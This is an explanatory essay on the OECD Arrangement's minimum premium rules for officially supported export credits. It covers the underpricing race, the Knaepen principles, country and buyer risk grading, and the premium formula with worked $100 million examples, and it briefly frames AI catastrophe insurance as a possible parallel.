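# OECD Minimum Premium Rules for Export Credits and the Case for a Price Floor on AI Catastrophe Backstops

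## Export credits, premiums and the race the rules were meant to stop

An export credit is a loan that lets a foreign buyer pay for goods over several years while the exporter receives its money more or less at once. Banks make some of these loans without government support, but they often want that support when the loan is for a power station or railway in a risky country. Most exporting countries therefore have an export credit agency (ECA), which insures or guarantees the bank's loan or lends the money itself. The ECA charges a premium for taking on the risk that the borrower does not repay.

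That premium is easy to underprice. A government that wants its exporters to win orders can charge 4% for a risk worth 6%, and the losses will appear only years later, when loans go bad. Rival governments can do the same. Since 1999 most rich exporting countries have kept to a minimum premium agreed under the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits, a non-binding 1978 agreement whose members meet at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Governments could also be tempted to underprice other cover against large losses when they compete for the industry that buys it. Catastrophe cover for AI developers is one such case, and the export credit floor is a possible precedent.

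### One sale, from contract to last instalment

Levit, a law professor and former lawyer at the Export-Import Bank of the United States (Ex-Im Bank), the American ECA, gives a simple example in *The Dynamics of International Trade Finance Regulation* (2004). General Electric hopes to sell a $10 million gas turbine to a power project in Brazil, and Siemens and Mitsubishi want the same order. The buyer compares the machines on price, reliability and efficiency. It would also rather not pay cash, so it asks each bidder for a financing package, which becomes part of the bid.

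General Electric could offer no financing and probably lose. It could carry the Brazilian debt on its own balance sheet, which ties up money it would rather invest. It could go to a commercial bank, but the bank may have no appetite for Brazilian risk that year, or may charge heavily for it. That leaves the ECA. Suppose General Electric wins with a loan from a bank to the buyer (a "buyer credit") and a guarantee from the ECA. The sale then runs like this:

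1. The buyer pays at least 15% of the contract, $1.5 million, out of its own pocket. The current rules, in the OECD's *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026), make this down payment compulsory and cap official support at 85% of the export contract value (with a separate allowance for costs in the buyer's own country).
2. A bank lends the buyer the remaining $8.5 million. The money goes to General Electric as each amount falls due under the contract, so the exporter is in much the same position as if it had sold for cash.
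3. The ECA guarantees the loan. If the buyer misses a payment, the ECA pays the bank and then tries to recover the money from the buyer.
4. The buyer repays the bank, normally in equal instalments. Over ten years that might be twenty half-yearly payments of $425,000, plus interest on whatever is still outstanding.

UK Export Finance (UKEF), the British ECA, sells a guarantee of this kind, the *Buyer Credit Facility*. It protects the bank against non-payment of principal and interest "for whatever reasons". The loan runs for at least two years, and the export contract must be worth at least £5 million. In a variant, the supplier credit, the bank lends to the exporter, who still owes the bank if the buyer defaults.

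When the state only insures or guarantees, as here, its support is called pure cover. The alternative is official financing support, which includes direct loans to the buyer, refinancing of the bank's loan and interest rate subsidies, according to the OECD's *Export credits*.

The financing carries two charges, interest for the use of money over time and premium for the risk that it isn't repaid, and the rules keep them separate. In pure cover, the bank collects the interest and the ECA collects the premium. When the ECA lends directly, it collects both and may include the premium in the interest rate, but under the OECD text it must still report the two components separately to the other governments.

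Premium is charged separately because the minimum interest rate doesn't cover the risk of a particular loan. For fixed-rate official loans, governments must charge at least the Commercial Interest Reference Rate (CIRR), which is currently a government bond yield plus one percentage point. The CIRR should correspond closely to the rate for a first-class borrower. If the bond yields 4%, the minimum is 5%, however risky the buyer is. The premium therefore has to cover the particular risk of lending to a Brazilian power project. According to the OECD's *Financing terms and conditions*, it comes on top of the CIRR.

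The two charges are also close substitutes for the buyer. On a loan repaid in twenty equal half-yearly instalments, the average dollar stays outstanding for 5.25 years, so taking two percentage points off an up-front premium is worth about as much to the buyer as taking 0.4 points a year off the interest rate, before discounting. If a rule fixed the interest rate but ignored the premium, a government could give the same subsidy by cutting the premium. The current text also bars the reverse, since cheap official lending may not "offset or compensate, in part or in full" for the proper risk premium.

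### The arithmetic of undercutting

To keep the sums round, suppose the ECA covers the whole of a larger sale, worth $100 million. (With a 15% down payment, the dollar totals below would be 15% smaller.) Expected losses are 6%, meaning that over many such loans the ECA would lose $6 of every $100 it covered, after recoveries. Ignoring running costs, a 6% premium breaks even.

Two governments back rival bidders with equally good products at equal prices. If both charge a 6% premium on a $100 million loan, each wins about half of such tenders and neither loses money. If one government then cuts its premium to 4%, its bidder's package becomes $2 million cheaper and wins. The other government matches the cut at the next tender, and the orders split evenly again. Each government now loses $2 million to the foreign buyer on every sale it supports, and its exporters win no more orders than before.

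Whether a government would start doing this depends on how much it values an export order, in jobs, tax and political credit. Suppose it values the order at $10 million, beyond the cost of the cover. The average results per tender, in millions of dollars, are then as follows, with government A's first.

| | B charges 6% | B charges 4% |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 6%** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **A charges 4%** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

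A does better by charging 4% whatever B does. It gets 8 instead of 5 if B does not charge 4%, and 4 instead of 0 if B does. The same is true for B, so both charge 4% and get 4 each, when they could have had 5 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best individual choice leaves both worse off than if both had shown restraint. A commentary from the Mercatus Center, an American free-market think tank, uses the same term for export subsidies in general.

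The dilemma needs some assumptions, and not all of them hold in every tender:

- Financing has to tip the order. If one turbine is clearly better, a cheaper premium changes nothing and the government that offers it has wasted its money.
- Each government must value the order enough, and must give no weight to the other's losses. Undercutting by $2 million wins the order for certain, where matching prices win it half the time, so this particular cut pays only if the order is worth more than $4 million. A government that valued the order at $3 million would not cut by two points. It would still gain by cutting one.
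- Cheap cover must not create new orders. If it did, both countries would get something for their $2 million, and the subsidy would look less like pure waste.
- Both governments must put the expected loss at 6%. A government that sincerely believes the risk is worth 4% isn't defecting by its own lights, though its rival will see no difference.
- Neither government can make a promise that the other can rely on.

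The last assumption is the weakest, and it is the one an agreement has to address. Governments compete in tender after tender, so each could hold to 6% if it expected its rival to answer a cut now with a cut in a later tender. That works only if the rival finds out about the cut, and outsiders don't ordinarily see the premium on a particular loan. The table also leaves out a problem of timing. The order arrives now and the losses arrive over a decade, so the minister who takes credit for the order may have left office long before the claims come in.

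Once both governments charge 4%, whichever drops to 3% wins the whole tender again, at a further cost of $1 million. Because the order is worth $10 million, the same incentive to undercut remains until the premium reaches zero, at which point each government loses $6 million on every sale it supports.

Something like this happened with interest rates. In the 1960s and 1970s, as Levit recounts, many ECAs lent at below-market rates, and without rules the subsidies tended to climb. A policy brief by RESPECT (2020), a research project at the European University Institute, calls the outcome a "race to the bottom" with significant costs for public budgets.

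There is some evidence that premiums are still under downward pressure. UKEF's policy is to set the lowest premium it can, subject to the agreed international minimum, its own estimate of the risk and some targets for its whole portfolio. In practice it prices the vast majority of its medium and long-term business at the international minimum. This suggests that the minimum, rather than UKEF's own risk estimate, determines the price of most deals. It doesn't prove that UKEF would sell below cost without the minimum, since its risk estimate would still limit how low it could go.

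### What the Arrangement is

The Arrangement is meant to make exporters compete on the quality and price of their goods instead of on the generosity of their governments' financing. It limits the terms governments may offer by setting a maximum loan length (15 years under the standard rules), a maximum share of the contract that the state may support, a minimum interest rate and a minimum premium.

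Although the Arrangement's rules are detailed, the OECD text describes it as a "Gentlemen's Agreement" among its members, whom it calls Participants. It is neither a treaty nor an OECD Act, although OECD staff serve as its secretariat and monitor how governments apply it. A Participant can leave by giving 180 days' written notice, up from 60 days in the 1997 version. The obligation is stronger for the European Union's member states, because the Community wrote the Arrangement into its own law by a Council Decision of April 1978. Governments also have an incentive to comply, because export credits that follow the Arrangement enjoy a safe haven in the subsidy rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), as the OECD's *Arrangement and sector understandings* notes.

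The OECD text lists eleven Participants. The United States and Canada belong, as do Japan, Korea, Australia and New Zealand. The other five are the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye. The EU holds a single seat for all its members, including some that do not belong to the OECD, such as Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania. Korea joined in 1997 and Türkiye in 2018, but China has never joined. The United Kingdom took its own seat again in June 2021, after it left the EU.

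The Arrangement covers official support with a repayment term of two years or more for exports of goods and services, including financial leases. It excludes military equipment, agricultural commodities and shorter credits, which finance most everyday trade. The Arrangement also restricts tied aid, which the recipient must spend on the donor's own exports, because a government barred from offering a cheap export loan could otherwise relabel the loan as development assistance.

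### Interest rates first, premiums twenty years later

Governments closed off the different forms of subsidy in sequence. A smaller group of OECD countries reached a "Consensus" on export credits in 1976. Governments adopted the Arrangement, which built on that Consensus, on 22 February 1978, and it took effect on 1 April. According to the OECD's *Evolution of the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026), the Participants raised the minimum interest rates in 1983 and introduced Commercial Interest Reference Rates (CIRRs) for currencies with low interest rates. In 1994 they agreed the Schaerer Package, which extended the CIRR system to all countries from September 1995.

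By then the rules controlled interest rates fairly well but did not control premiums at all. In pure cover, where a private bank lends and sets its own interest rate, the premium is the only price the state charges. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision amending the Decision of 4 April 1978* (1998), the Arrangement dealt with the credits themselves but left out insurance, guarantees and the premiums for them, all of which could play "a major role in distorting competition". The Commission's explanatory memorandum put no figure on that distortion. Ex-Im Bank's *Long-Term Exposure Fee Advice* also describes the fee for the risk of non-payment as one of the last major aspects of official export finance that no rule covered.

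The Participants had acknowledged the problem in a 1994 statement of principle, and a group of experts started on the technical questions the same year. Formal negotiations began in spring 1997 and took only a few months. The resulting agreement, the Knaepen Package of 20 June 1997, set minimum premiums for country and sovereign risk, the risk of lending into a given country and to its government. It came into force on 1 April 1999 for all Participants except Korea, which had until 1 April 2002 to phase in the minimums.

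Knaepen set minimum premiums for sovereign borrowers, but most buyers are not governments. For a private company or a bank, each ECA added whatever surcharge it saw fit to the sovereign minimum. Ex-Im Bank's *Risk Premia*, a chapter of its report on competition in 2003, shows how widely the results varied. For sovereign borrowers, nearly all the agencies of the G7 countries charged the minimum or slightly more. For other borrowers in Mexico, Ex-Im Bank's average surcharge was 5% of the minimum premium, while one of its counterparts charged 121%. In Turkey, average surcharges ranged from 1% to 119%. Some of that spread may reflect different buyers, since each figure is an average over the agency's own business, but much of it came from how the agencies set surcharges. European agencies tended to add a fixed surcharge for each class of borrower, while Ex-Im Bank judged borrowers one at a time,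 which was usually cheaper.

In 2010 the Participants agreed on the Malzkuhn-Drysdale Package, which added the missing common framework for pricing the buyer's own credit risk. It entered the text in September 2011. In November 2016 they adopted specific minimum premium rules for "market benchmark" countries, which are rich countries where private finance is generally available. Those rules entered the text in February 2017.

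Until July 2023, each step had tightened the premium rules or widened their reach. That month's modernisation instead lowered the minimum premiums for weaker borrowers (rated BB+ or worse) on long loans outside the market benchmark countries. It also lengthened the permitted repayment terms. The political mood had shifted some years earlier. *Will OECD Governments Avoid the Path Towards a New Credit War* (2019), published in the academic journal *Global Policy* that September, found little high-level concern in the OECD about unfair subsidies and considerable interest in scaling up official finance. A second phase of modernisation is now under discussion, and the business lobby presented its priorities for it in June 2026, according to Business at OECD's *OECD Export Credits Consultation* (2026).

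### The two Knaepen principles

The Knaepen Package rested on two principles, and both survive almost unchanged in the current text.

The first is that premiums must be risk-based and "shall not be inadequate to cover long-term operating costs and losses". The double negative comes from WTO subsidy law. This means an ECA must charge more for riskier loans and break even over the long run.

The second is that premiums must converge, so that two ECAs covering the same risk charge about the same. This is difficult because ECAs sell products of different quality. An unconditional guarantee of a bank's whole loan is worth more than an insurance policy that pays 95% of a claim after a waiting period. If both cost 5%, the agency selling the guarantee is undercutting the other, even though their headline prices match. So the OECD describes convergence from the exporter's perspective, with prices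 that reflect the quality of the cover.

Convergence alone would not stop governments from offering the same subsidy. In the earlier example, two governments both charge 4% for a risk worth 6%. Neither exporter has an advantage, but each treasury loses $2 million on every $100 million it covers. Under an agreement that required only equal premiums, this would count as a success. Such an agreement might even make matters worse, since a government that wanted to return to 6% would be departing from the common price.

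Adequacy alone also fails, because it is tested across the whole portfolio over many years. A government can pass the test while undercutting its rivals, for example by charging 4% on contested sales and 8% on the rest. Governments may also disagree in good faith about what is adequate. If one puts the expected loss at 5% and another at 7%, each can charge enough to cover its costs as it sees them, and the first will win the orders.

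A common minimum deals with both failures, provided that the Participants set it high enough to cover the losses. Today's rule therefore sets a minimum premium rate for each loan, using a shared formula based mainly on the country, the buyer and the length of the risk. The floor ensures that the state breaks even, which is a lower standard than a market price. A private insurer also has to earn a return on the capital it holds against bad years, while an ECA backed by a treasury can do without one.

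## How countries and buyers are sorted by risk

Two of the main inputs to that formula are grades, one for the borrower's country and one for the borrower, whom the OECD text calls the obligor. All Participants use the same country grade, but each ECA normally assigns its own grade to the borrower. An ECA that wants to undercut a rival can therefore do little to change Brazil's grade, but it can grade a Brazilian power company generously.

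### The country grade

A country's grade reflects how likely it is to service its external debts. The OECD text counts five kinds of event:

- The buyer's government, or the agency through which payments pass, orders a general halt to repayments.
- Political events, economic difficulties or new laws abroad prevent or delay the transfer of money already paid.
- The buyer's country declares that a payment in local currency settles the debt, even if the currency has fallen and the money no longer covers what the buyer owes.
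- A foreign government takes some other measure that prevents repayment.
- War, expropriation, revolution, a natural disaster or a nuclear accident intervenes.

In all five cases a solvent buyer may fail to pay. Suppose the Brazilian project has earned enough reais for its next instalment, but the central bank has no dollars to sell. The lender doesn't get its money, and the ECA pays the claim. This risk is different from a government defaulting on its own bonds, so the OECD's *Country risk classification* warns against comparing the grades with rating agencies' sovereign ratings. It likens the grades instead to "country ceilings", which cap the rating an agency will normally give any borrower in a country.

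The Participants place each country in one of eight categories, from 0 (lowest risk) to 7. They start with the Country Risk Assessment Model, which dates from 1997. Its three groups of indicators cover the country's financial situation, its economic situation and its payment experience, meaning how its borrowers have paid the Participants' ECAs. *Country risk ratings in an age of geopolitical upheaval and climate change* (Toft and della Faille, 2025) explains that the model uses past defaults across many countries to estimate the probability of default over the medium to long term.

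Credendo, the Belgian agency, runs this model for the group and describes a similar one of its own in more detail. The financial indicators in that model include external debt ratios and foreign exchange reserves, and the economic indicators include fiscal policy, savings, investment and the diversity of exports. For payment experience, Credendo combines its own records with those of other OECD credit insurers, including debts rescheduled in the Paris Club, where creditor governments renegotiate what other states owe them.

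Country experts from the ECAs then review each country's result and adjust it for political and other risks that the model misses. About 140 countries go through this process each year, and the experts always have the final say, according to *OECD updates country risk assessment model*, an article by EKN, the Swedish ECA. The experts' grades had been moving further from the model's, which was one reason for a revision that took effect in January 2024. The new model gives more weight to governance, institutions and climate risk.

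The experts meet several times a year and review every country at least annually, or sooner if something fundamental changes. After the invasion of Ukraine, they held an extraordinary review and moved Russia from category 4 to category 7, effective 18 March 2022 (Export Insights, *New country risk classifications for Russia and Belarus*, 2022). The OECD secretariat announces each change immediately and publishes the list, partly so that governments outside the Arrangement can follow the same rules. Every ECA must start charging at least the new category's minimum within five working days, so after a downgrade it may still close deals at the old, lower rate for a few days.

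### Countries with no minimum, or too low a minimum

Category 0 has no minimum premium rate because the Participants consider its country risk negligible. The remaining risk comes mostly from the buyer. The Participants stopped classifying high-income OECD and euro area countries in January 2013, which left Singapore as the only country in category 0, according to the OECD's *Country Risk Classifications of the Participants to the Arrangement* (2024). Category 0 and the unclassified countries both fall under the market benchmark rules, which require ECAs to follow private prices.

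A country enters or leaves the high-income group only after its World Bank income class has stayed the same for two consecutive years, so one unusual year doesn't change how ECAs price its loans. Some very small countries have no grade because they rarely receive official export credits. Each ECA may put these countries in whatever category it thinks appropriate, according to the Luxembourg agency ODL.

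At the other end of the scale, category 7 has no upper limit on risk. Argentina joined Iraq and Somalia there in January 2002. A minimum that suits the safest country in the category will be too low for the riskiest, so under the text the "highest risk" countries should "in principle" pay more than the category 7 minimum. The ECA providing the cover decides how much more. The common floor is therefore least precise where expected losses are largest, and two governments competing for an order in a war zone have no agreed surcharge to stop them from undercutting each other.

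### Grading the buyer

Brazil moved to category 4 in October 2015 and was still there in the OECD's June 2024 list. To price a loan to a Brazilian company, the ECA must also place the company in a buyer risk category. These categories run from SOV+ (better than the sovereign) through CC0 (the sovereign or its equivalent) down to CC5. The ECA makes its own estimate of the company's credit rating, ignoring any security for the loan, and looks up the category in an agreed table, part of which is shown below.

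| Buyer category | Credit quality | Agency rating in a category 1 country | In category 4 | In category 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | Very good | AAA to AA- | BB+ to BB | B |
| CC2 | Above average | A+ to A- | BB- | B- or worse |
| CC3 | Average | BBB+ to BBB- | B+ | – |
| CC4 | Below average | BB+ to BB | B | – |
| CC5 | Weak | BB- or worse | B- or worse | – |

Buyer categories are relative to the buyer's country. A company with a B+ rating is an average buyer (CC3) in Brazil but would be a very good one (CC1) in a category 6 country. The country part of the premium already charges for the risks that all local borrowers share, so the buyer part adds only the risk specific to the company.

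A finance ministry or central bank goes into CC0, and a state-owned power or oil company with a near monopoly can too if the government is very likely to rescue it. SOV+ is for exceptional companies that could keep paying while their own government was in default, and its minimum premium is 10% below the sovereign's. These companies typically have large earnings in foreign currency, plants abroad or a strong foreign owner. A project that sells its electricity at home for reais would normally not qualify for SOV+.

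To use SOV+, an ECA usually needs an agency rating that puts the company above its government. However, the Participants also assess sovereigns separately and publish a list of those whose risk is significantly higher than their country's, and companies in those countries can enter SOV+ without the higher rating. A government can be listed when it has borrowed too much but still lets private firms buy dollars and pay their debts.

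If a creditworthy third party guarantees the whole loan, the ECA may use the guarantor's grades instead of the buyer's. It must then take both the country grade and the credit grade from the guarantor, so it can't combine the guarantor's safer country with the buyer's better credit.

This leaves a lot to the ECA's judgement. The official descriptions of neighbouring categories overlap, so a company with "good" cash generation fits both CC1 and CC2. The OECD secretariat's *Possible Use of Risk Premiums for Assessing the Concessionality of Loans* (2014), a discussion note for aid statisticians, describes the buyer component of the minimum as "mostly discretionary".

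As one check, an ECA must notify the other Participants in advance when it prices a non-sovereign buyer at CC0 or SOV+, or grades a company better than the company's best rating from any rating agency. Notification doesn't stop the ECA from using the grade, but it lets rivals see it.

The rules are weakest for companies that no agency rates. An ECA may place an unrated Brazilian firm in CC1 without triggering either duty. The rules are stricter in market benchmark countries, where an ECA must give notice if it grades an unrated buyer CC2 or better. This seems backwards, because private prices provide an independent check in rich countries but often don't exist in poor ones.

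### When rival agencies disagree

If two ECAs competing for the same deal put the buyer in different categories, they must try to agree on one. If they can't, the ECA that chose the stricter category may use the more lenient one.

Two agencies might disagree about a Brazilian company seeking a $100 million loan with a ten-year horizon of risk, with agency A putting it in CC2 and agency B in CC3. Under the current formula, for a standard insurance policy covering 95% of the loan, the CC3 minimum is higher by about 1.2 percentage points, or $1.2 million. A has no need to compromise, because it keeps CC2 if the talks fail. B can hold out for CC3, but it can't make A charge more, so it must either match the CC2 minimum or risk losing the order. The talks will therefore probably end at CC2, and if they fail, both agencies will probably charge the CC2 minimum anyway.

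A may be right about the buyer, of course. But the rule pulls grades downward even when every agency is honest and right on average. Suppose the buyer truly belongs in CC3, and each agency independently has a 50% chance of seeing this, a 25% chance of putting it in CC2 and a 25% chance of putting it in CC4. A single agency is as likely to be too lenient as too strict. If two compete and both end up at the more lenient grade, the result is too lenient 44% of the time and too strict only 6% of the time. With three agencies, the figures are 58% and under 2%. (Real agencies read the same accounts and make some of the same mistakes, so the actual pull is probably weaker.)

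Strategic grading makes this worse. An ECA that expects competition can start with a generous grade, knowing that the talks can't force it to adopt a stricter one. It can grade an unrated buyer as favourably as CC1 without notifying anyone in advance. If the agency mostly charges the minimum, as UKEF does, a more generous grade will usually lower the price.

There is still a decent case for the rule, because it lets a cautious ECA grade honestly and lower its premium only when it faces a competitor. Without the rule, the ECA would lose orders whenever a rival judged the risk to be lower, and it would learn to grade too leniently in advance, even on deals where no rival ever appeared.

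The Participants could instead have made the stricter grade binding when talks failed. Then A would have to persuade B, and the bias would be toward stricter grades. But one agency could raise the price for everyone, which might suit a government whose exporter had the better turbine and didn't need cheap finance. The buyer might also turn to a Chinese lender outside the Arrangement. Alternatively, an outside assessor could decide, which would remove the bias but cause some delay. The Participants' rule is quick and keeps the bidders on equal terms, but it protects exporters better than it protects treasuries.

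The common buyer scale doesn't seem to have removed all differences in price. The *2014 Competitiveness Report* (2015) from EXIM, the American export credit agency, described EXIM's medium-term fees as relatively high and less flexible than those of other export credit agencies. Either stricter buyer grades or a decision to charge more than the minimum could explain this.

### Do the grades predict losses?

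There is little published evidence on how well the country model predicts defaults. Credendo tests the model against several decades of defaults and ECA payment records, and according to EKN, the developers consider the revised version statistically very strong. But EKN's article gives no sample size or error rate, and the people who ran the test also helped build the model. There seems to be no independent study comparing the country categories with later defaults.

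Della Faille told EKN that the country categories correlate substantially with agency ratings, but gave no figure. The 2014 OECD note includes a table in which four donor governments matched Moody's ratings to the categories for use in aid statistics. They paired category 1 with A ratings, category 2 with Baa, and so on down to B3 for category 7. The table covers a single point in time and doesn't test the categories against defaults. The four governments also wanted to add an eighth category for countries rated Caa, which shows how broad category 7 is. Their market-based risk premium was 6 percentage points for B3 and 8.5 for Caa.

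Two well-known crises give a rough idea of how well the experts' ratings anticipate default. Argentina was in category 5 at the start of 1999. The experts moved it to 6 in May 2000 and to 7 in January 2002, a few weeks after the government had stopped paying its foreign debts. They anticipated some of the trouble, but the last change came too late for any loan already made. Lebanon was already in category 7 in January 2011, nine years before its government defaulted. That rating may reflect foresight, but many countries stay in category 7 for years without defaulting.

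Iceland was in category 0 in 2011, even though it had restricted the movement of capital out of the country since 2008. The country grade is meant to capture such restrictions. Greece also stayed in category 0 through its debt restructuring of March 2012. Rich countries probably received a 0 because of their status, without a real assessment, as Poland's move from 2 to 0 in a single step in October 2011 suggests. If so, these cases show only that the experts didn't assess this risk in rich countries, not that they misjudged it.

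### Can the sellers of cover grade the risk?

The members of the country experts' group come from the export credit agencies (ECAs), whose prices depend on the grades. Credendo chairs the group and runs the model, and it also sells cover. The OECD has only an administrative role. Even so, the OECD calls the group "an independent technical sub-body" of the Participants and says that its procedures keep politics out.

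Using the same country grade for every Participant reduces the conflict of interest. If the experts move Brazil from category 4 to 3, every Participant's minimum falls together, and no government gains an advantage over the others. A government gains only if its exporters are unusually strong in Brazil, or if cheaper cover wins orders that would have gone to exporters in countries outside the Arrangement. The greater danger is that all the members share an interest in low premiums, while the taxpayers who would pay for the losses have no separate representation.

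Because the agencies pool their payment records, if Brazilian borrowers fall behind on loans that one agency has covered, the arrears count in a model that all the agencies use. That would make it harder for a government to argue that its favourite customer is safe. The collective review also includes experts whose exporters sell little to the country being graded, and who have no reason to grade it generously. Unlike a rating agency, an ECA loses money when its grade is too generous, though often only years later.

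An individual agency can also charge more than the common grade requires, as Credendo's board may do whenever it thinks the risk is higher. But in a contested tender, charging more means losing to a rival that charges the minimum, so one careful agency can't correct a grade that the group has set too low.

Outsiders can't tell how well these safeguards work. The public list gives each country's final category but not the model's result, and the discussions are confidential. EKN mentions a growing gap between the model and the experts but doesn't say whether the experts were stricter or more lenient. If the Participants published the model's results, even several years late, anyone could check whether the experts lowered the model's risk ratings more often than they raised them.

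Buyer grades get much less scrutiny than country grades. No standing group reviews them, and a rival normally learns of a generous grade only from a notification or by competing for the same deal.

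## The minimum premium formula and a worked calculation

Once an ECA has graded the country and the buyer, it can calculate the minimum premium rate (MPR) with a formula that uses the two grades, the length of the loan, the share of the loan that the ECA covers and several adjustments. The MPR is a percentage of the loan principal, calculated as if the borrower paid the whole premium when it first drew money.

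ECAs may collect the premium in different ways. Finnvera, the Finnish agency, normally charges a flat fee on each amount the borrower draws. It also considers capital market prices and competing offers before setting the final rate, so it treats the minimum as a lower bound, whereas UKEF mostly charges the minimum.

### The formula

The OECD text of January 2026 gives the formula for countries in categories 1 to 7, and the OECD's updates up to early September 2026 list no later version. The original is a single long line. It is easier to follow in three steps:

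```
country part = (a × HOR + b) × (max(PCC, PCP) ÷ 0.95) × (1 − LCF)

buyer part   = c × HOR × (PCC ÷ 0.95) × (1 − CEF)

MPR          = (country part + buyer part)
               × QPF × PCF × BTSF × (1 − min(TERM, 0.15))
```

For a standard policy with no adjustments, the minimum premium simplifies to the sum of a country part, a × HOR + b, and a buyer part, c × HOR.

- **a** and **b** depend on the country category. The ECA charges a for each year of risk, and b once, however short the loan.
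- **c** depends on both the buyer category and the country category. It is zero for the government itself and for any borrower graded as its equal or better.
- **HOR** is the horizon of risk in years, which is half the disbursement period plus the whole repayment period.
- **PCC** and **PCP** are the shares of the loan that the ECA covers against commercial (buyer) risk and political (country) risk. The Participants set the coefficients for 95% cover, so at 95% the fraction equals 1.
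- **LCF** (local currency factor) and **CEF** (credit enhancement factor) are discounts for features of the loan that reduce the risk.
- **QPF** (quality of product factor) and **PCF** (percentage of cover factor) make better cover cost more.
- **BTSF** (better than sovereign factor) is 0.9 for a borrower in category SOV+ and 1 for everyone else.
- **TERM** is a discount for long loans to weaker borrowers, added in 2023.

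These are the coefficients, with one row for each country category:

| Country category | a | b | c for CC1 | c for CC2 | c for CC3 | c for CC4 | c for CC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.350 | 0.110 | 0.200 | 0.270 | 0.405 | 0.630 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.350 | 0.120 | 0.212 | 0.320 | 0.459 | 0.675 |
| 3 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.110 | 0.223 | 0.320 | 0.495 | 0.720 |
| 4 | 0.550 | 0.350 | 0.100 | 0.234 | 0.350 | 0.540 | 0.810 |
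| 5 | 0.740 | 0.750 | 0.100 | 0.246 | 0.380 | 0.621 | – |
| 6 | 0.900 | 1.200 | 0.100 | 0.258 | 0.480 | – | – |
| 7 | 1.100 | 1.800 | 0.125 | 0.271 | – | – | – |

The horizon assumes equal half-yearly instalments. The ECA converts any other schedule into an equivalent standard one, because a government could otherwise offer a nominal ten-year loan with most of the repayment at the end, which keeps more money at risk for longer. It takes the average time in years that a dollar stays outstanding during repayment, subtracts 0.25 and divides by 0.5. A standard ten-year loan has an average of 5.25 years, which converts back to ten. If back-loading the instalments raises the average to 6.25 years, the loan counts as a twelve-year loan and costs more to cover.

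### A $100 million loan

Suppose the government of a category 5 country borrows $100 million to buy a power station. It draws the money over two years and repays it over the next ten. The exporter's ECA sells a standard insurance policy covering 95% of the loan.

1. The horizon of risk is 2 × 0.5 + 10 = 11 years.
2. The country part is 0.740 × 11 + 0.750 = 8.89.
3. The buyer part is zero, because the borrower is the government.
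4. The horizon exceeds ten years by one, and governments in categories 5 to 7 qualify for the TERM discount, which is 1.8% here. So 8.89 × 0.982 = 8.73.

The minimum premium is 8.73% of the principal, or $8.73 million.

If the borrower is instead an average private company (CC3), the buyer part is 0.380 × 11 = 4.18. The two parts add up to 13.07, and the same discount reduces this to 12.83%, or $12.83 million. The company's credit risk adds about $4.1 million to the price of covering the same power station.

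The same loan would cost the following in each country category, as a percentage of principal:

| Country category | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 1.34 | 2.55 | 4.20 | 6.40 | 8.73 | 10.90 | 13.65 |
| Average company (CC3) | 4.31 | 5.96 | 7.58 | 10.07 | 12.83 | 16.09 | – |

A country's move from category 4 to category 7, such as Russia's in March 2022, more than doubles the minimum premium for a government borrower, from $6.40 million to $13.65 million.

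Spreading these figures over the life of the loan makes them comparable to an interest rate. The average dollar is outstanding for about 6.25 years, including the two-year disbursement period, when on average half the loan has been disbursed. An up-front premium of 8.73% therefore equals about 1.4 percentage points a year on the outstanding balance, before discounting. The private company's premium equals about 2.1 points.

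### Why a better guarantee costs more

The convergence principle requires better cover to cost more. A bank with an unconditional guarantee of the whole loss has less to dispute if the borrower defaults, so it will probably lend at a lower interest rate than it would with insurance covering 95% of the loss. If one ECA sold the guarantee and its rival sold the insurance at the same 8.73% premium, the guarantee would contain a hidden discount.

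The Participants therefore try to base the price difference on how much more the better product is worth to the exporter and its bank, which may be more than the extra cost to the ECA. If ECAs charged only for the extra cost, the agency with the better product could still win orders through its financing.

The OECD text sorts cover into three classes, partly by who bears the interest that accrues during the claims waiting period, the time between a missed payment and the ECA's payout. Insurance that covers this interest at no extra charge is standard, as is a direct loan from the ECA. Insurance that leaves it out, or charges properly for it, is below standard and earns a small discount. Guarantees are above standard and carry a surcharge of the same size. A separate surcharge applies when the ECA covers more than 95% of the loan, and rises linearly to the figures in the second row below.

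| Country category | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surcharge for a guarantee (% of premium) | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Surcharge for 100% cover (% of premium) | 0 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1.64 | 3.66 | 5.88 | 8.60 |

A 100% guarantee for the category 5 government costs 9.69%, about $960,000 more than the standard policy. Roughly $460,000 of that pays for covering another 5% of the loan, $160,000 is the surcharge for a guarantee, and $340,000 is the surcharge for full cover. The surcharge for full cover grows with country risk, which makes sense because full cover helps the exporter more in riskier countries. A bank hardly minds keeping 5% of a loan to a very safe country, but in category 7 it may refuse to or charge heavily for it.

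The guarantee surcharge looks small. In category 1 it is less than $5,000 on a $100 million loan to the government, and in category 5 it equals about 0.025 percentage points of interest a year. If banks charge even 0.05 points less on a guaranteed loan than on an insured one with the same percentage of cover, the exporter with the guarantee still has an advantage. The text doesn't explain how the Participants chose these factors, although it lists them for regular review.

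### Lawful ways to lower the premium

An ECA may charge less than the standard minimum if the loan has features that make it safer. The four main ways to do this each have their own limit. Most of the examples below use the category 5 company that would otherwise pay 12.83%. The offshore escrow example uses a state oil company that the ECA grades as equal to its government, so it would otherwise pay 8.73%.

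| Method | Limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee from a third party | The guarantor's own minimum | 12.83% to 5.41%, with a CC1 guarantor in category 3 |
| Offshore escrow account | One country category | 8.73% to 6.40% |
| Loan in local currency | 20% off the country part | 12.83% to 11.09% |
| Security for the lender | 35% off the buyer part | 12.83% to 11.40% |

A third-party guarantee can lower the price most, because the ECA may replace both of the borrower's grades with the guarantor's. In the example, this saves $7.4 million. The guarantee must be irrevocable, payable on demand, enforceable in the guarantor's country and last as long as the loan. If it covers only half of the debt, the ECA prices that half at the guarantor's rate and the rest at the borrower's. The saving has no fixed cap, so much depends on whether the guarantor is "creditworthy in relation to the size of the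 guaranteed debt", which is largely for the ECA to judge. If the guarantor is in a rich country, the ECA must follow the market-based rules for such countries instead.

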